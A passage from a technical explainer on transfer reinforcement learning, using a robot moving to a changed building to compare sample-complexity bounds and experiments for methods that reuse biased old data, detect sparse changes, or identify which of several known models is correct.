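Suppose the robot has tried an action 10,000 times in the old building and 100 times in the new one, and wants to estimate the average value of the next location. Values lie between 0 and 10, so n samples leave a typical error of at most about 5/√n. For the 100 new samples alone, that is 0.5. If the robot averages all 10,100 samples, the noise falls to 0.05, but 99% of the samples come from the old building. With n new samples and m old ones, the error is at most about

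5/√(n+m) + Hν × m/(n+m)

The second term is an allowance for bias multiplied by the share of old samples. Half the allowance would be enough, because an ℓ1 change of ν moves only ν/2 of the probability. The total is 0.15 if ν = 0.01, so the old samples help a lot, but it rises to 1.04 if ν = 0.1, and the robot does better without them.

Old samples also become less useful as new ones arrive. With ν = 0.01, the new samples alone are more accurate than the pool after about 1,400 tries. The same trade-off between noise and staleness sets the best window under continuous drift.

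Giving old samples less weight gains little when there are many of them. With unlimited old data, the error bound for a mixture is a weighted average of Hν and 5/√n, which is never below the smaller of the two. The robot may as well use only the better source.

### Two estimates for every action

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues for low regret, MIN-UCB-VI, makes this choice separately for each pair. Before every episode, it works backwards from the last step:

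1. It estimates the value of each action twice, once from the new samples and once from the pool.
2. It adds a margin for error to each estimate. The margin for the pool includes the allowance for bias.
3. It keeps the smaller of the two results, and the robot takes the action for which this number is highest.

In the example with ν = 0.01, the new samples might give 5 ± 0.5 and the pool 4.9 ± 0.15. The two optimistic values are then 5.5 and 5.05, and the algorithm keeps 5.05. With high probability, neither is below the true value, so the smaller one is still optimistic but more accurate. If the old data clearly show that an action is bad, its optimistic value starts low and the robot wastes few episodes on it.

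After the robot finishes exploring, a second algorithm, MAX-LCB-VI, chooses the final policy from all the data. It subtracts each estimate's margin from that estimate and keeps the larger result, 4.75 instead of 4.5. Together, the two algorithms use the range where the two estimates' ranges overlap, from 4.75 to 5.05.

The cautious estimates also reduce how much the data have to cover. An action with few samples gets a large margin and therefore a low value, so the robot won't choose it just because a few tries went well. To recognise the best policy, the robot needs many samples along that policy's route but not elsewhere.

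### How good the final policy is

Wu and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

H × min{ √(SA/K), Hν_max + √(S/(N_src/C + K/A)) }

on average over the starting states. Here K is the number of new episodes, N_src the number of old ones, and ν_max the largest of the bounds ν(s,a). The constant C measures how well the old data cover what the best policy for the new building does.

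The first expression in the minimum is what the robot achieves if it ignores the old data. Setting H√(SA/K) to 0.5 gives 400,000 episodes, the same number the robot needs to learn a fixed building from scratch.

The second expression applies when the robot uses the old data. Its first term, H²ν_max, is a loss that more samples cannot reduce. For an allowed error of 0.5, ν_max has to be below 0.005. The simulation lemma gives a bound on the same scale for the loss of a robot that knows the old building exactly and keeps its old policy. Old samples can therefore help the robot at most about as much as an exact model of the old building would.

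The rest of the second expression is the noise term. Because it adds N_src/C and K/A, one old episode replaces A/C new ones. C is the largest value, over all pairs and steps, of the probability that the best policy is at that pair at that step in the new building, divided by the probability that the old robot was there at the same step in the old building. If the old robot followed the policy that is now best, and nothing has changed, C is 1. If it visited one pair a hundredth as often as the best policy does, C is at least 100. If the best route now uses a corridor that the old robot never entered, C is infinite and the old data drop out of the bound. Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing C.

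The table shows how many new episodes the formula requires for an error of 0.5.

| Largest change, ν_max | 300,000 old episodes, C = 10 | 2 million old episodes, C = 10 | 2 million old episodes, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 325,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| 0.01 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

A change of 0.001 uses up 0.1 of the allowed error, which leaves 0.4 for noise and raises the amount of data needed by more than half. A large, well-chosen log can supply the extra data, but one with poor coverage cannot. If the change is 0.01, even unlimited old data do not reduce the number of new samples needed.

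Because the theorem uses ν_max, it can overstate how many new samples the algorithm needs. An earlier step in the proof adds up the errors along the best policy's route, using the smaller of the new-data error and the pool error at each pair. By that count, one waxed floor means the robot has to learn one pair from new samples. In the final formula, the same floor makes ν_max 0.6, which cancels the benefit of the old data at every pair.

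The proof also assumes that the new episodes visit each pair as often as the best policy does, which need not be true when two routes are equally good. This part of the worst-case bound looks repairable by comparing the final policy with the policies that the robot followed while exploring, whose average loss is small.

Coverage affects regret differently, because the new samples may all go to the pairs that the old data cover worst. Suppose 500 of the robot's pairs have 10,000 old samples each, the other 500 have none, and the robot takes a million new steps. In the worst case, the robot visits only the 500 pairs without old samples, and each gets 2,000 new ones. Without the old data, each of the 1,000 pairs would get 1,000. The five million old samples therefore lower the regret bound by only about 30%, even if nothing has changed.

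### What no algorithm can improve on

The lower bound of Wu and colleagues has the same form as their upper bound, but with A replaced by M, the smaller of A and C:

H × min{ √(SM/K), Hν_max + √(S/(N_src/C + K/M)) }

Their construction resembles the rooms, workshop and cupboard in the proof by Qu and colleagues, except that each better action can already have a smaller advantage in the old data. An advantage of x in the new building is x − Hν_max in the old one, or zero if that is negative. With x = 0.2 and ν_max = 0.01, the old advantage is 0.1. Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many samples, so an old sample of that action is worth a quarter of a new one.

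When C is at least A, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. When C is smaller, they differ in how much new data the robot needs. With C = 2 and no useful old data, the lower bound is 80,000 new episodes and the upper bound is 400,000.

The factor M comes from *Policy Finetuning* (2021), which studies old data from an unchanged environment. In that setting, every method that combines old and new data needs on the order of H³S × min{C, A}/ε² episodes in the worst case, when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Good coverage narrows down which actions can be best. If C = 2, the old robot took the best action at least about half the time wherever the best policy goes, so a new robot that knew C could skip any action the old one rarely took. MAX-LCB-VI doesn't use this information, and the bounds don't show how much using it would save.

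### When the bias has to be smaller than the gap

If the best action in every state leads by at least g, the old data can tolerate more bias. The number of new episodes that Wu and colleagues require is then on the order of

A × [ H³S/(εg) − (N_src/C) × (1 − H²ν_max/g) ]

where a negative factor or total counts as zero. The last factor is a discount on every old episode. With g = 1, an old episode keeps 80% of its worth at ν_max = 0.002, half at 0.005 and nothing at 0.01.

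The formula with the gap helps when the allowed error is small. For ε = 0.05, the worst-case formula requires 40 million new episodes, and old data can reduce that only if ν_max is below 0.0005. The formula with the gap starts from 20 million. If the robot has 10 million old episodes with C = 10 and ν_max = 0.005, they save another 5 million, because the bias has to be small compared with g instead of ε. For ε = 0.5, the formula with the gap gives 2 million episodes before any saving, so the worst-case formula is the better one to use.

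The reason for the discount is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, introduced the method of keeping the smaller of two optimistic estimates for bandits. To rule out an action that trails by Δ, the agent has to estimate its reward with an error below Δ. If bias can take up ω of that, only Δ − ω is left for noise, and the number of samples needed rises from about 1/Δ² to 1/(Δ−ω)². Each old sample is therefore worth

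(1 − ω/Δ)²

of a new one, and nothing once ω reaches Δ. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound.

The direction of the bias also matters. In their formula, ω is the stated bound on the bias plus the amount by which the old data overrate the action. Suppose a bad action trails the best one by 1 and the stated bound is 0.4. If the old data are accurate, ω is 0.4 and an old sample is worth 36% of a new one. If they overrate the action by 0.4, ω is 0.8 and an old sample is worth 4% of a new one. If they underrate it by 0.4, ω is zero and an old sample is worth as much as a new one, because the error makes the bad action look worse. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (2025) extends this kind of saving to problems where the agent chooses several actions at once.

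In an MDP, the bias builds up over the steps of an episode. The regret bound for MIN-UCB-VI has the same squared discount, but it requires H³ν to be below the gap for small changes. With a gap of 1, the robot can use old data about a pair only if ν is below 0.001, or below 0.000025 with the theorem's constant of 40. Wu and colleagues note that a finer analysis could improve the dependence on the horizon.

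Their gap-dependent lower bound for the final policy also differs from the upper bound by a factor of H² in the leading term, rather than the factor of H they describe. The limits on the bias differ by H² too. For a gap of 0.25, the upper bound gives old data no value once ν_max reaches 0.0025, but the lower bound makes old data worthless only once ν_max reaches 0.25. The value of old data across the hundredfold range in between remains an open question.

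### Why the robot needs a bound on the bias

As with ruling out actions, all these savings depend on a bound from outside the robot's data. Cheung and Lyu show why with an example of two bandits that have identical old data but different best actions.

Suppose the robot can take route A or route B, and the reward for each trip varies with a standard deviation of 1. In the old building, B's reward was 0.1 lower than A's on average. In the new building, either nothing has changed or B's is now 0.1 higher. Using only new data, the robot would need on the order of 100 trips along B, times a logarithmic factor, to tell which is true.

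A robot that relies on its old data might take B only 10 times. This works well in the first building. In the second, the average of 10 trips has an error of about 0.3, so the robot will often fail to detect that B has improved. It then loses 0.1 on almost every trip, or about 1,000 over 10,000 trips. A standard algorithm without old data would lose on the order of log(10,000)/0.1, or about 90, so relying on the old data saves at most 90 and risks losing about 1,000.

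More old data would not help, since even a perfect record of the old building would be the same in both cases. The only protection is to try B often enough to detect the change, which gives up the saving. Cheung and Lyu prove that any method that clearly beats the standard algorithm in the first case must do worse than the standard algorithm in the second.

The proof concerns regret, but *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) establishes the same limit for the number of samples needed to identify the best action. Given a valid bound on the bias, its algorithm uses the overlap of the two ranges, as MIN-UCB-VI and MAX-LCB-VI do together.

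*Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) proves a similar result for a seller setting prices, but calls it conservative because the seller can in practice estimate a bound with methods such as cross-validation. This is reasonable if the seller has seen how much demand changed between earlier markets, but less so if the estimate has to come from new samples.

Overstating ν is safe but reduces the saving, while understating it can cause the same failure as with route B. Wu and colleagues offer a version of MIN-UCB-VI that tries several guesses for ν and favours those that work well. If the bias is large, this version's regret bound is H√(SA) times the bound for learning from new data alone, or about 316 times for the robot.

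### Experiments

Cheung and Lyu tested their method on bandits with four actions, averaging over 100 runs. In one experiment, the agent had 10,000 old samples of each action and made 10,000 new choices. With a tight bound on the bias, the method had much lower regret than the standard algorithm. With a loose bound, the two performed about the same, while methods that always used the old data did worse. Adding old data increased the method's advantage when the stated bound was 0.1 but made little difference when it was 0.3.

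Wu and colleagues used a grid with 16 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps. Each action moved the agent in the intended direction with a fixed probability and otherwise in one of the other three directions at random. In the regret experiments, the success probability was 0.95 in the new grid and 0.75, 0.45 or 0.25 in the old one. Across different amounts of bias and old data, MIN-UCB-VI had lower regret than the same kind of algorithm run without old data. A version that always used the pooled estimate could do worse than learning from scratch when the bias was large.

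The tests of the final policy varied the success probability in the old grid from 0.85 down to 0.15. MAX-LCB-VI outperformed the method without old data throughout, while two methods that always relied on the pool quickly got worse as the bias grew. One of them, which made no allowance for bias, got much worse with 1,000 old episodes. In a separate test, old data collected by the new grid's best policy led to better final policies than randomly collected data at every level of bias, as the coverage constant C would suggest.

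The theorems do not explain these gains. Even the smallest change in the final-policy experiments, from 0.85 to 0.95, is an ℓ1 distance of about 0.2, which makes H²ν about 80, although an episode's total reward cannot exceed 20. Wu and colleagues also set the scale of the error margins to 0.01, far below the constants in their proofs. A likelier explanation is that a moderate increase in slipping leaves the best direction unchanged in most places, so the old data still show which direction is best. But this cannot explain all the gains, because at a success probability of 0.25, all four actions in the old grid have the same effect and the old data contain no information about the best direction.

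## What is saved when only a few parts of the environment change?

When a builder closes one corridor, perhaps 20 of the robot's 1,000 state-action pairs change. If the robot knows which 20, and its old data describe the others accurately enough, it only has to relearn those 20. At 4,000 samples per pair, that takes 80,000 samples instead of 4 million.

Usually the robot has no such list and must find the changed pairs itself. The number of samples this takes depends on how much the pairs changed. To notice a shift of β, which in this section is a total variation distance, the robot has to estimate the whole distribution of the next location to within a fraction of β, which takes about S/β² samples per pair. A locked door might shift a distribution by 0.5, which would take about 400 samples to detect. With a generative model, the robot could check all 1,000 pairs with 400,000 samples and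 relearn 20 of them with another 80,000, for about an eighth of the usual total. If the shift were only 0.16, the check alone would take about 4 million samples, so the robot might as well relearn everything.

### Searching first and relearning afterwards

A robot that has to travel to each state-action pair needs more samples to find the ones that changed. HySRL, Qu and colleagues' algorithm for separable shifts, works in this setting, with episodes of H steps. It must be given β, the smallest possible change at any pair that changed. It also needs a number σ such that, for every pair, some policy reaches that pair at some step with probability at least σ.

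1. HySRL first checks whether a search is worthwhile. If σβ is at most ε√(S/H), it ignores the old data and learns from scratch.
2. Otherwise, it explores without regard to reward. It gives each pair an uncertainty score, which combines the noise in that pair's own estimate with the uncertainty of the places it leads to. The robot always takes the action with the highest score. It stops when every estimated distribution is within β/4 of the true one.
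3. It marks a pair as changed if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than β/2.
4. It then looks for a good policy, using old data at the unmarked pairs and new data at the marked ones. It explores with optimistic values until it can guarantee an error of at most ε.

The threshold of β/2 works because the old estimates, like the new ones, are within β/4 of the truth. If a pair has not changed, its two estimates differ by at most β/4 + β/4 = β/2. If it has changed by β or more, they differ by at least β − β/2 = β/2. So with high probability, the marked pairs are exactly the changed ones.

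If k pairs have changed, the number of new samples is on the order of

H³k/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

or the usual H³SA/ε², whichever is smaller. The first term is the cost of relearning and the second is the cost of the search. Only the first depends on the allowed error ε. The table shows both for the robot, with 20 changed pairs, H = 10 and σ = β = 0.5.

| Allowed error ε | From scratch | Search | Relearning | HySRL in total |
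|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 million | 160 million | 80,000 | 4 million (ignores old data) |
| 0.05 | 400 million | 160 million | 8 million | 168 million |
| 0.01 | 10 billion | 160 million | 200 million | 360 million |

At the robot's usual error of 0.5, HySRL saves no samples. Even if σ and β were both 1, the search would need 10 million samples. The savings begin when ε falls below about 0.32σβ, and they become large only when the engineer wants a very accurate policy.

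The search term allows 400 visits to each pair and 400 steps of travel per visit, and the travel figure seems too high. A robot that already knew the best route to a pair would reach it in at least half of its ten-step episodes, so it would need about 20 steps per visit, or 8 million steps for the whole search. An old map should often provide such routes, but HySRL does not use it to find them.

HySRL also needs a large old log, with about H³/ε² + S/β² samples of every pair. For ε = 0.05 that is 400,000 samples per pair, as many as a fresh learner would collect in the new building. If the log has too few samples of a pair, HySRL can treat that pair as if it had changed. Doing this for 100 pairs in addition to the 20 that changed would raise the samples needed for relearning from 8 million to 48 million. If the robot has logs from several old buildings, it searches once and relearns only the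 pairs that differ from all of them.

### Small changes and places that are hard to reach

Both of HySRL's assumptions concern the search. Reachability matters because the robot must visit every pair often enough to check it, even pairs that contribute almost nothing to its reward. If the robot can reach one cupboard in only 1% of its episodes, σ falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the search bound rises 2,500-fold, to 400 billion samples. The relearning term does not depend on σ, because an error in a place the robot rarely visits reduces its average reward only slightly.

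Wu and colleagues object that reaching every changed region may be infeasible in very large environments or where safety limits exploration. The robot, for example, would have to drive down the stairs repeatedly to check whether doing so is still harmful.

Separability rules out changes smaller than β. If such a change goes unmarked, the robot keeps using old data that are wrong, and collecting more samples elsewhere does not correct the error. These small errors can add up over an episode, as in the simulation lemma. Qu and colleagues argue that engineers can often estimate β in advance, and that differences such as a new kitchen layout or moved obstacles on a road usually affect only a small part of the environment. For gradual wear, though, the engineer would have to choose a small β, which would make the search much longer.

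### The GridWorld experiment

Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on the slippery grid that Wu and colleagues later reused. A move succeeded with probability 0.95 in both environments, but the new one added three traps that the agent could not leave, so at most 12 of the 64 state-action pairs changed. The agent had data from 100,000 episodes in the old environment and assumed β = 0.45 and σ = 0.25.

HySRL found the optimal policy after about 1 million new samples, averaged over five runs. BPI-UCBVI, a strong method that learns without old data, improved more slowly.

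The theorem does not explain the size of this gain. For the error of 0.1 used here, the formulas give 42 million samples for HySRL and 51 million for learning from scratch, a saving of less than a fifth. Qu and colleagues multiplied the exploration bonuses by 0.002 for both methods and the corresponding term in HySRL's search by one millionth. This made the search far shorter than the one in the proof, and the experiment suggests that a short search can be enough in practice.

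A second test broke the separability assumption. The probability of a successful move in the new grid ranged from 0.55 to 0.9, a shift of 0.05 to 0.4, while HySRL still assumed that every change was at least 0.45. Its policies were only slightly worse and still beat those of BPI-UCBVI after 100,000 episodes. HySRL probably detected some of these shifts, because it marks any difference above β/2, which is 0.225 here. The smaller shifts may have done little harm because extra slipping often leaves the best direction unchanged, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

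### Why the worst-case theorem still holds

Qu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an old model saves no samples. This can happen even when few state-action pairs change. In their example with 98 rooms, one action per room improves, so 98 of the 1,000 pairs change. A robot given a list of those pairs would know almost everything it needs, but without the list it needs many samples to find them because the improvements are so small.

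In the proof, the size of the change is chosen after ε is fixed. For H = 10, the hard environment has shifts of about 0.48ε, but HySRL starts a search only if β is more than about 3.2ε. Asking for a smaller error doesn't help, because the shifts in the hard environment then shrink too.

HySRL's guarantee treats the size of the change, measured by β, as fixed before the target error ε is chosen. For example, a locked door shifts the robot's transition probabilities by the same amount whether the engineer asks for an error of 0.5 or 0.01. Once ε is small enough compared with β, finding the locked door takes fewer samples than relearning the whole building.

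### A separate history for each entry

When small changes recur, searching for all of them each time would take many samples. The method in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) doesn't require changes to have a minimum size, because it chooses how much old data to use separately for each part of the model. The paper divides time into deployments, periods of H observations during which the environment stays fixed. (H is not the length of an episode here.) Between deployments, at most a fraction q of the rewards and at most a fraction q of the individual transition probabilities change, by any amount.

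The algorithm chooses a history separately for every reward and for every pair's row of transition probabilities:

1. It starts with the data from the current deployment and computes a confidence range for the estimate.
2. It adds earlier deployments one at a time, most recent first, and computes a new range after each addition.
3. It stops when the ranges no longer have a value in common, and keeps the longest history for which they still did.
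4. It picks an estimate from the overlap, then plans with the resulting model.

For example, suppose the average reward of an action fell from 0.8 to 0.5, and the robot has data from three deployments since then. Each deployment provided 100 observations of this reward, and the margin for n observations is 1/√n.

| Deployments used | Average reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.442–0.558 |
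| 4 | 0.575 | 0.525–0.625 |
| 5 | 0.620 | 0.575–0.665 |

The ranges for up to four deployments all contain the values from 0.525 to 0.558, but the fifth range lies above these values. The algorithm therefore keeps four deployments, one of which is out of date, and takes the middle of the overlap, 0.54. The out-of-date data moved the estimate by 0.04, but the estimate stayed within the range from the three valid deployments. The method therefore works without requiring changes to exceed a minimum size, because a change too small to detect causes an error no larger than the uncertainty that the valid data would have left anyway.

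The main result concerns the average loss over a long series of deployments, including the time right after each change. If q is at most 2/S, the algorithm needs to store summaries of only about 1/q past deployments, and its long-run average loss is at most on the order of

√(q/H)

with the other properties of the environment held fixed. The square root reflects how long each part of the model stays valid. If 2% of the rows change at each boundary, a typical row lasts about 50 deployments, so its estimate can draw on about 50 times as much data as the current deployment provides.

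The robot saves less data than this suggests. Its policy uses one action at each of 100 locations, and if 20 pairs change, all 20 may be among the 100 it uses, which would make a fifth of the relevant model new. Maity and colleagues account for this with a limit on the share of time any policy can spend at one pair. In this example, with 10 actions, the limit cannot be tight enough to reduce the required data by more than a factor of five. In the hard environment with 98 improved actions, the best policy uses exactly the pairs that changed, so the bound gives no saving, which agrees with the worst-case theorem.

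The theorem also requires a lot of data, because its proof is as loose as the naive analysis of a fixed environment. For the theorem to guarantee an average loss of 0.5, the robot would need at least about 800 million observations per deployment, ignoring constants and logarithms, although 4 million are enough to learn a fixed building from scratch. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the loss depends on q than for planning how much data to collect.

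It also assumes that the learner knows q and when each deployment begins and ends. Observations must be independent draws that cover every pair with at least some minimum probability. This is closer to a generative model than to a robot that has to walk to each state, so the result leaves out the samples needed for exploration. The storage rule can also keep more deployments than necessary. If the 20 changed rows each have two altered probabilities, q is 0.0004 and the rule calls for 2,500 stored deployments. If rewards are fixed, about 50 would be enough, because few rows stay unchanged for much longer than that.

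Maity and colleagues compared their method, which keeps separate histories for different parts of the model, with three others in an environment with 50 states and 4 actions, averaging over 50 runs. One of the others restarted at every boundary, another used all past data, and the third used a single shared history, cut to the shortest that any part required. Over the last 40 deployments, separate histories gave a 28.2% lower loss than the shared one when four rewards and four rows changed at each boundary, and a 65.2% lower loss when only one of each changed. A single changed row is enough to shorten the shared history for everything else, so separate histories help more when the other rows stay valid for longer. The loss from using all past data kept rising as deployments accumulated. The test somewhat favoured methods with long histories, because changes occurred only within a fixed fifth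 of the state-action pairs.

### Comparing regions instead of pairs

A walking robot with continuous joint angles never visits the same state twice, so it cannot compare old and new data pair by pair. LoDADA, the method in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026), compares regions instead. It learns from a large dataset from the old environment and a small one from the new environment, without further exploration.

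LoDADA groups transitions by where they end and trains a classifier in each group to tell old transitions from new ones. If the classifier can easily separate them, the environment has probably changed there. LoDADA keeps 90% of the old transitions in the groups with the smallest estimated change, 80% in the middle groups and 70% in the groups with the largest. It also gives less weight to individual transitions that look out of place.

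In one set of simulated locomotion tasks, Xia and colleagues used 5,000 transitions from the unchanged environment and added noise to the old log, with a different amount in each region. LoDADA's total score was 29.3% higher than the next best method's, compared with 15.5% higher when gravity or friction changed everywhere. The larger gain fits the idea that local comparisons help most when the mismatch is local. However, the test imperfectly models a sparse change, because every region received some noise and the dynamics stayed the same.

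Choosing the regions involves the same trade-off as HySRL's search. If there are too few groups, changed and unchanged places are grouped together, and if there are too many, each group has too little new data for a reliable comparison. On one task, 30 or 50 groups worked better than 10 or 100. Discarding more of the old data made the results worse because the remaining log no longer covered enough of the environment. HySRL can discard all old data at a changed pair because it can go back and collect more.

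### Small corrections to a shared model

An environment can also change in a few respects that affect many pairs at once. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (Chai, Chen and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car's physics and the rules of the road are the same in a city and on a motorway, but traffic patterns differ.

The UCB-TQL algorithm models transition probabilities with known features of state-action pairs and next states, linked by a large matrix. This matrix is the sum of a low-rank part, which a few underlying patterns can generate, and a sparse part, in which most entries are zero. The old and new environments share the low-rank part, and their sparse parts differ in only e entries. UCB-TQL estimates both parts from the old environment's data. After each episode in the new environment, it fits a correction with at most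 e non-zero entries, then chooses actions using optimistic value estimates.

Over K new episodes, its regret is at most on the order of

√(eH⁵K)

if the number of old episodes is on the order of K². The size of the matrix appears only in logarithms. For an average regret of ε per episode, this gives eH⁵/ε² episodes, so e has taken the place of N.

This can take more episodes than learning from scratch. If 20 of the robot's pairs each have two altered probabilities, e is 40, and the formula gives 16 million episodes for ε = 0.5, compared with 400,000 for learning from scratch. Because the formula contains a high power of H, it gives the smaller number only when the environment has more than about 40,000 pairs.

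The result also cannot be independent of size when the features are a table with one entry per pair. In Jiang's example with one special room, the change is as sparse as possible, yet any learner has to try the rooms to find it. The proof by Chai and colleagues requires the data to be informative about the whole matrix. Good features can achieve this because each observation then gives information about many pairs. In a plain table, each observation covers only one pair, so the learner has to search through the pairs as it does the rooms in Jiang's example.

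Luo, Gan and Cong (2026), in *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning*, apply sparse corrections to action values instead of transition probabilities, using only fixed logs. They write the value of an action as a weighted sum of d basis functions. At each step of value estimation, their method, DFQI, fits the weights for the old and new environments together, with a penalty that keeps most of the new weights equal to an average of the old ones. If s weights need correcting and old data are plentiful, the error from the correction is on the order of

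√(s log d / n)

where n is the number of new transitions used in each step. Without old data, the corresponding error is √(d/n). If 20 of 1,000 weights need correcting, the new environment has to supply about a seventh as much data for the same error. Finding the 20 adds only the factor log d, or about 7.

The search needs so few samples partly because the theorem assumes smooth transition and reward functions and data that cover the whole state space. Under these assumptions, no policy can spend most of its time in one tiny region, so missing a change there reduces reward only slightly. Jiang's example of a gate in a long wall violates these conditions.

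A sparse change in the environment can also change many action values. If a corridor closes, the robot's transition probabilities change only near the closure, but every location whose best route used the corridor loses value. DFQI may then have to correct many weights, while HySRL would relearn 20 pairs.

In simulations with two actions and three state variables, DFQI estimated action values more accurately than a learner that used no old data and an earlier method that fits the average and then the correction. The simulated environments differed in all nine entries of the matrix that determined rewards, so the gains did not depend on an obviously sparse change.

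Luo and colleagues also simulated sepsis patients using hospital records, with adults aged 18 to 49 as the old environment and those aged 65 or older as the new one. They varied the number of simulated treatment histories from the old environment between 250 and 2,000. With 100 histories from the new environment, DFQI's policies were better than those learned without transfer at every amount of old data. They were also generally better than the two-step method's, although the two were almost equal at 1,250 old histories. With 500 histories from the new environment, DFQI had the lowest average regret at every amount of old data.

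## What is saved when the environment is one of a few known models, or changes in a predictable way?

Suppose the robot's building changes often, but only among M = 5 conditions: normal, freshly waxed, crowded, under repair, or partly locked for the night. The robot has an exact model of each condition and has already computed the best policy for it. After a change, it only has to find out which model is now correct.

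Waxing lowers the chance that "go north" at the loading bay reaches the corridor from 0.8 to 0.5, so the normal and waxed models differ there by 0.3 in total variation distance. To tell them apart, the robot can try the action n times and count how often it reaches the corridor. It rules out the waxed model if the share is above 0.65 and the normal model otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of ruling out the correct model is at most e^(−0.045n), or about 1.2% for n = 98. Each test removes one candidate, so four tests reduce five models to one. If every two models differ by at least 0.3 at some state-action pair, the robot needs 4 × 98 = 392 samples to find the right one with probability at least 95%, compared with 4 million to learn the building from scratch.

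The number of samples doesn't depend on N or ε. The robot knows where any two models differ, so it doesn't have to search through the pairs. Once it has the right model, it also has the exact best policy, so the same 392 samples are enough for an error of 0.005. The number of possible next locations doesn't matter either. HySRL needed about S/β² samples per pair because it compared an old distribution with an unknown new one, whereas this robot only has to check one event whose probability it knows under both models.

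However, the list of models has to be complete, because the tests always leave one candidate, even if the building is in a sixth condition that the robot has never seen.

### Models that differ by very little

The number of samples per test grows as 1/x², where x is the difference between the two models. If x is 0.003 instead of 0.3, the four tests take 3.9 million samples, about as many as learning from scratch. If x is below 0.0025, the robot can skip the tests, because by the simulation lemma it loses at most 0.5 by using the wrong model's policy. Testing therefore takes the most samples when x is just above 0.0025.

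*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies M arbitrary models with no minimum difference between them. Its algorithm, MERL, keeps a list of plausible models and finds the best policy for each. From these, it picks the policy whose predicted value differs most between two models on the list. If the difference exceeds ε/4, the agent follows that policy for several times the effective horizon (about 51 steps for the robot) and compares its reward with both predictions. MERL deletes a model once its total prediction error is too large. If no difference exceeds ε/4, the remaining models agree closely enough, and the agent follows the best policy for one of them. MERL tests models against rewards instead of transition frequencies because it also covers environments that depend on their entire history, where the same situation may never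 recur.

With high probability, the agent's policy falls short by more than ε on at most about

M/((1−γ)³ε²)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues write N for the number of models, so their result looks like the usual N/ε² bound, but for the robot's five models it gives 20,000 instead of 4 million.

They also prove a matching lower bound, using an environment with four states and M actions. In model k, action k leads to a rewarding state with probability ½ + ε(1−γ), and every other action leads to one with probability ½. For the robot's γ and ε, the better action's advantage is 0.05, which takes about 100 tries to detect. After each try, the agent stays in the state it has reached for about ten steps, so testing one action takes about 1,000 steps. There are as many models as actions, so M is a quarter of the number of state-action pairs. Finding the right model means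 finding the better action, so having the list of models doesn't shorten the agent's search in this example.

Counting models can also make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose the robot knows everything about its building except the probability of slipping, which is the same everywhere. There are still infinitely many possible models, so Lattimore and colleagues group models whose values are within ε of each other under every policy and count the groups instead. This doubles the guaranteed error to 2ε, so the robot has to use ε = 0.25 to get an error of 0.5. By the simulation lemma, each group can then cover a range of about 0.0056 in the probability of slipping, which makes 180 groups. With 180 groups, the formula gives 2.9 million samples.

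The robot could count how often it slips. After about 32,000 steps, it knows the probability to within about 0.0028, which is accurate enough for an error of 0.5. The formula gives a much higher number of samples because it counts every group as a separate hypothesis, even though each slip is evidence about all of them. For the same reason, Lattimore and colleagues note that their bound is very weak for the class of all MDPs with S states, where it grows exponentially with S while the number of samples actually needed grows at most quadratically.

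### Choosing informative samples

In practice the models are estimates. *Sequential Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Tirinzoni, Poiani and Restelli, 2020) gives an algorithm, PTUM, for an agent with M approximate models. PTUM samples the state-action pair that best separates two of the models it hasn't ruled out. It scores a pair mainly by how much the models disagree about the reward or the average value of the next state, relative to how much that quantity varies between samples. It stops as soon as one model's best policy is good enough in all the remaining models. For example, if the normal and crowded buildings have the same best policy, the robot never has to tell them apart.

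The number of samples is at most on the order of

min{N, M} / I

where I is the score of the best single pair for separating the true model from the rival that is hardest to exclude. Rivals that are close enough to the truth don't count. If a remaining rival differs only on the scale of ε, I shrinks with ε² and the M/ε² bound returns.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. Suppose every floor in the real building is dry, and each of the other four models has one wet corridor in a different place. No single pair separates the dry building from all four, so I is zero and the bound is infinite. But PTUM could still check the four corridors one after another.

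A more serious restriction is how accurate the old models have to be. PTUM uses them only if their errors, including those in the average value of the next state, are below

ε(1−γ)/(4(1+γ))

which is 0.0066 for the robot. Otherwise it learns from scratch. Since n samples leave a typical error of up to 5/√n, the robot might need 580,000 old samples per pair for each model. That is about 145 times as many as it needs to learn one building to within 0.5. The method therefore makes sense when old data are cheap, or when the same conditions return so often that the robot can build up its models over many visits. Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect that a requirement of this order is nearly unavoidable in the worst case, because Feng and colleagues showed that a poor model alone cannot reduce the number of samples.

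Tirinzoni and colleagues also show how an agent can learn the models from a sequence of tasks. Their example is a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic in the early morning and moderate traffic in the afternoon. The agent knows how many kinds of task there are and when a new task begins, but not which kind it is. Each kind follows another with a fixed probability, so the sequence forms a hidden Markov model. Spectral methods, which recover hidden structure from correlations in the data, can estimate the models and the probabilities of moving between them.

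An agent can use the order of tasks to predict which one comes next. Suppose one of five models has a 90% chance of coming next. If it does, raising its odds to 19 to 1 takes about a sixth as much evidence, measured in log odds, as it would if all five were equally likely. In some of the simulations by Tirinzoni and colleagues, an agent that used the order of tasks did better than one that ignored it.

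### Finding the right model without a generative model

A robot that has to travel faces an extra difficulty. It may know that the loading bay would tell two models apart, but the best route there can depend on which model is correct. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for an agent that knows all M models exactly. They adapt an algorithm called Identify-then-Commit from earlier work:

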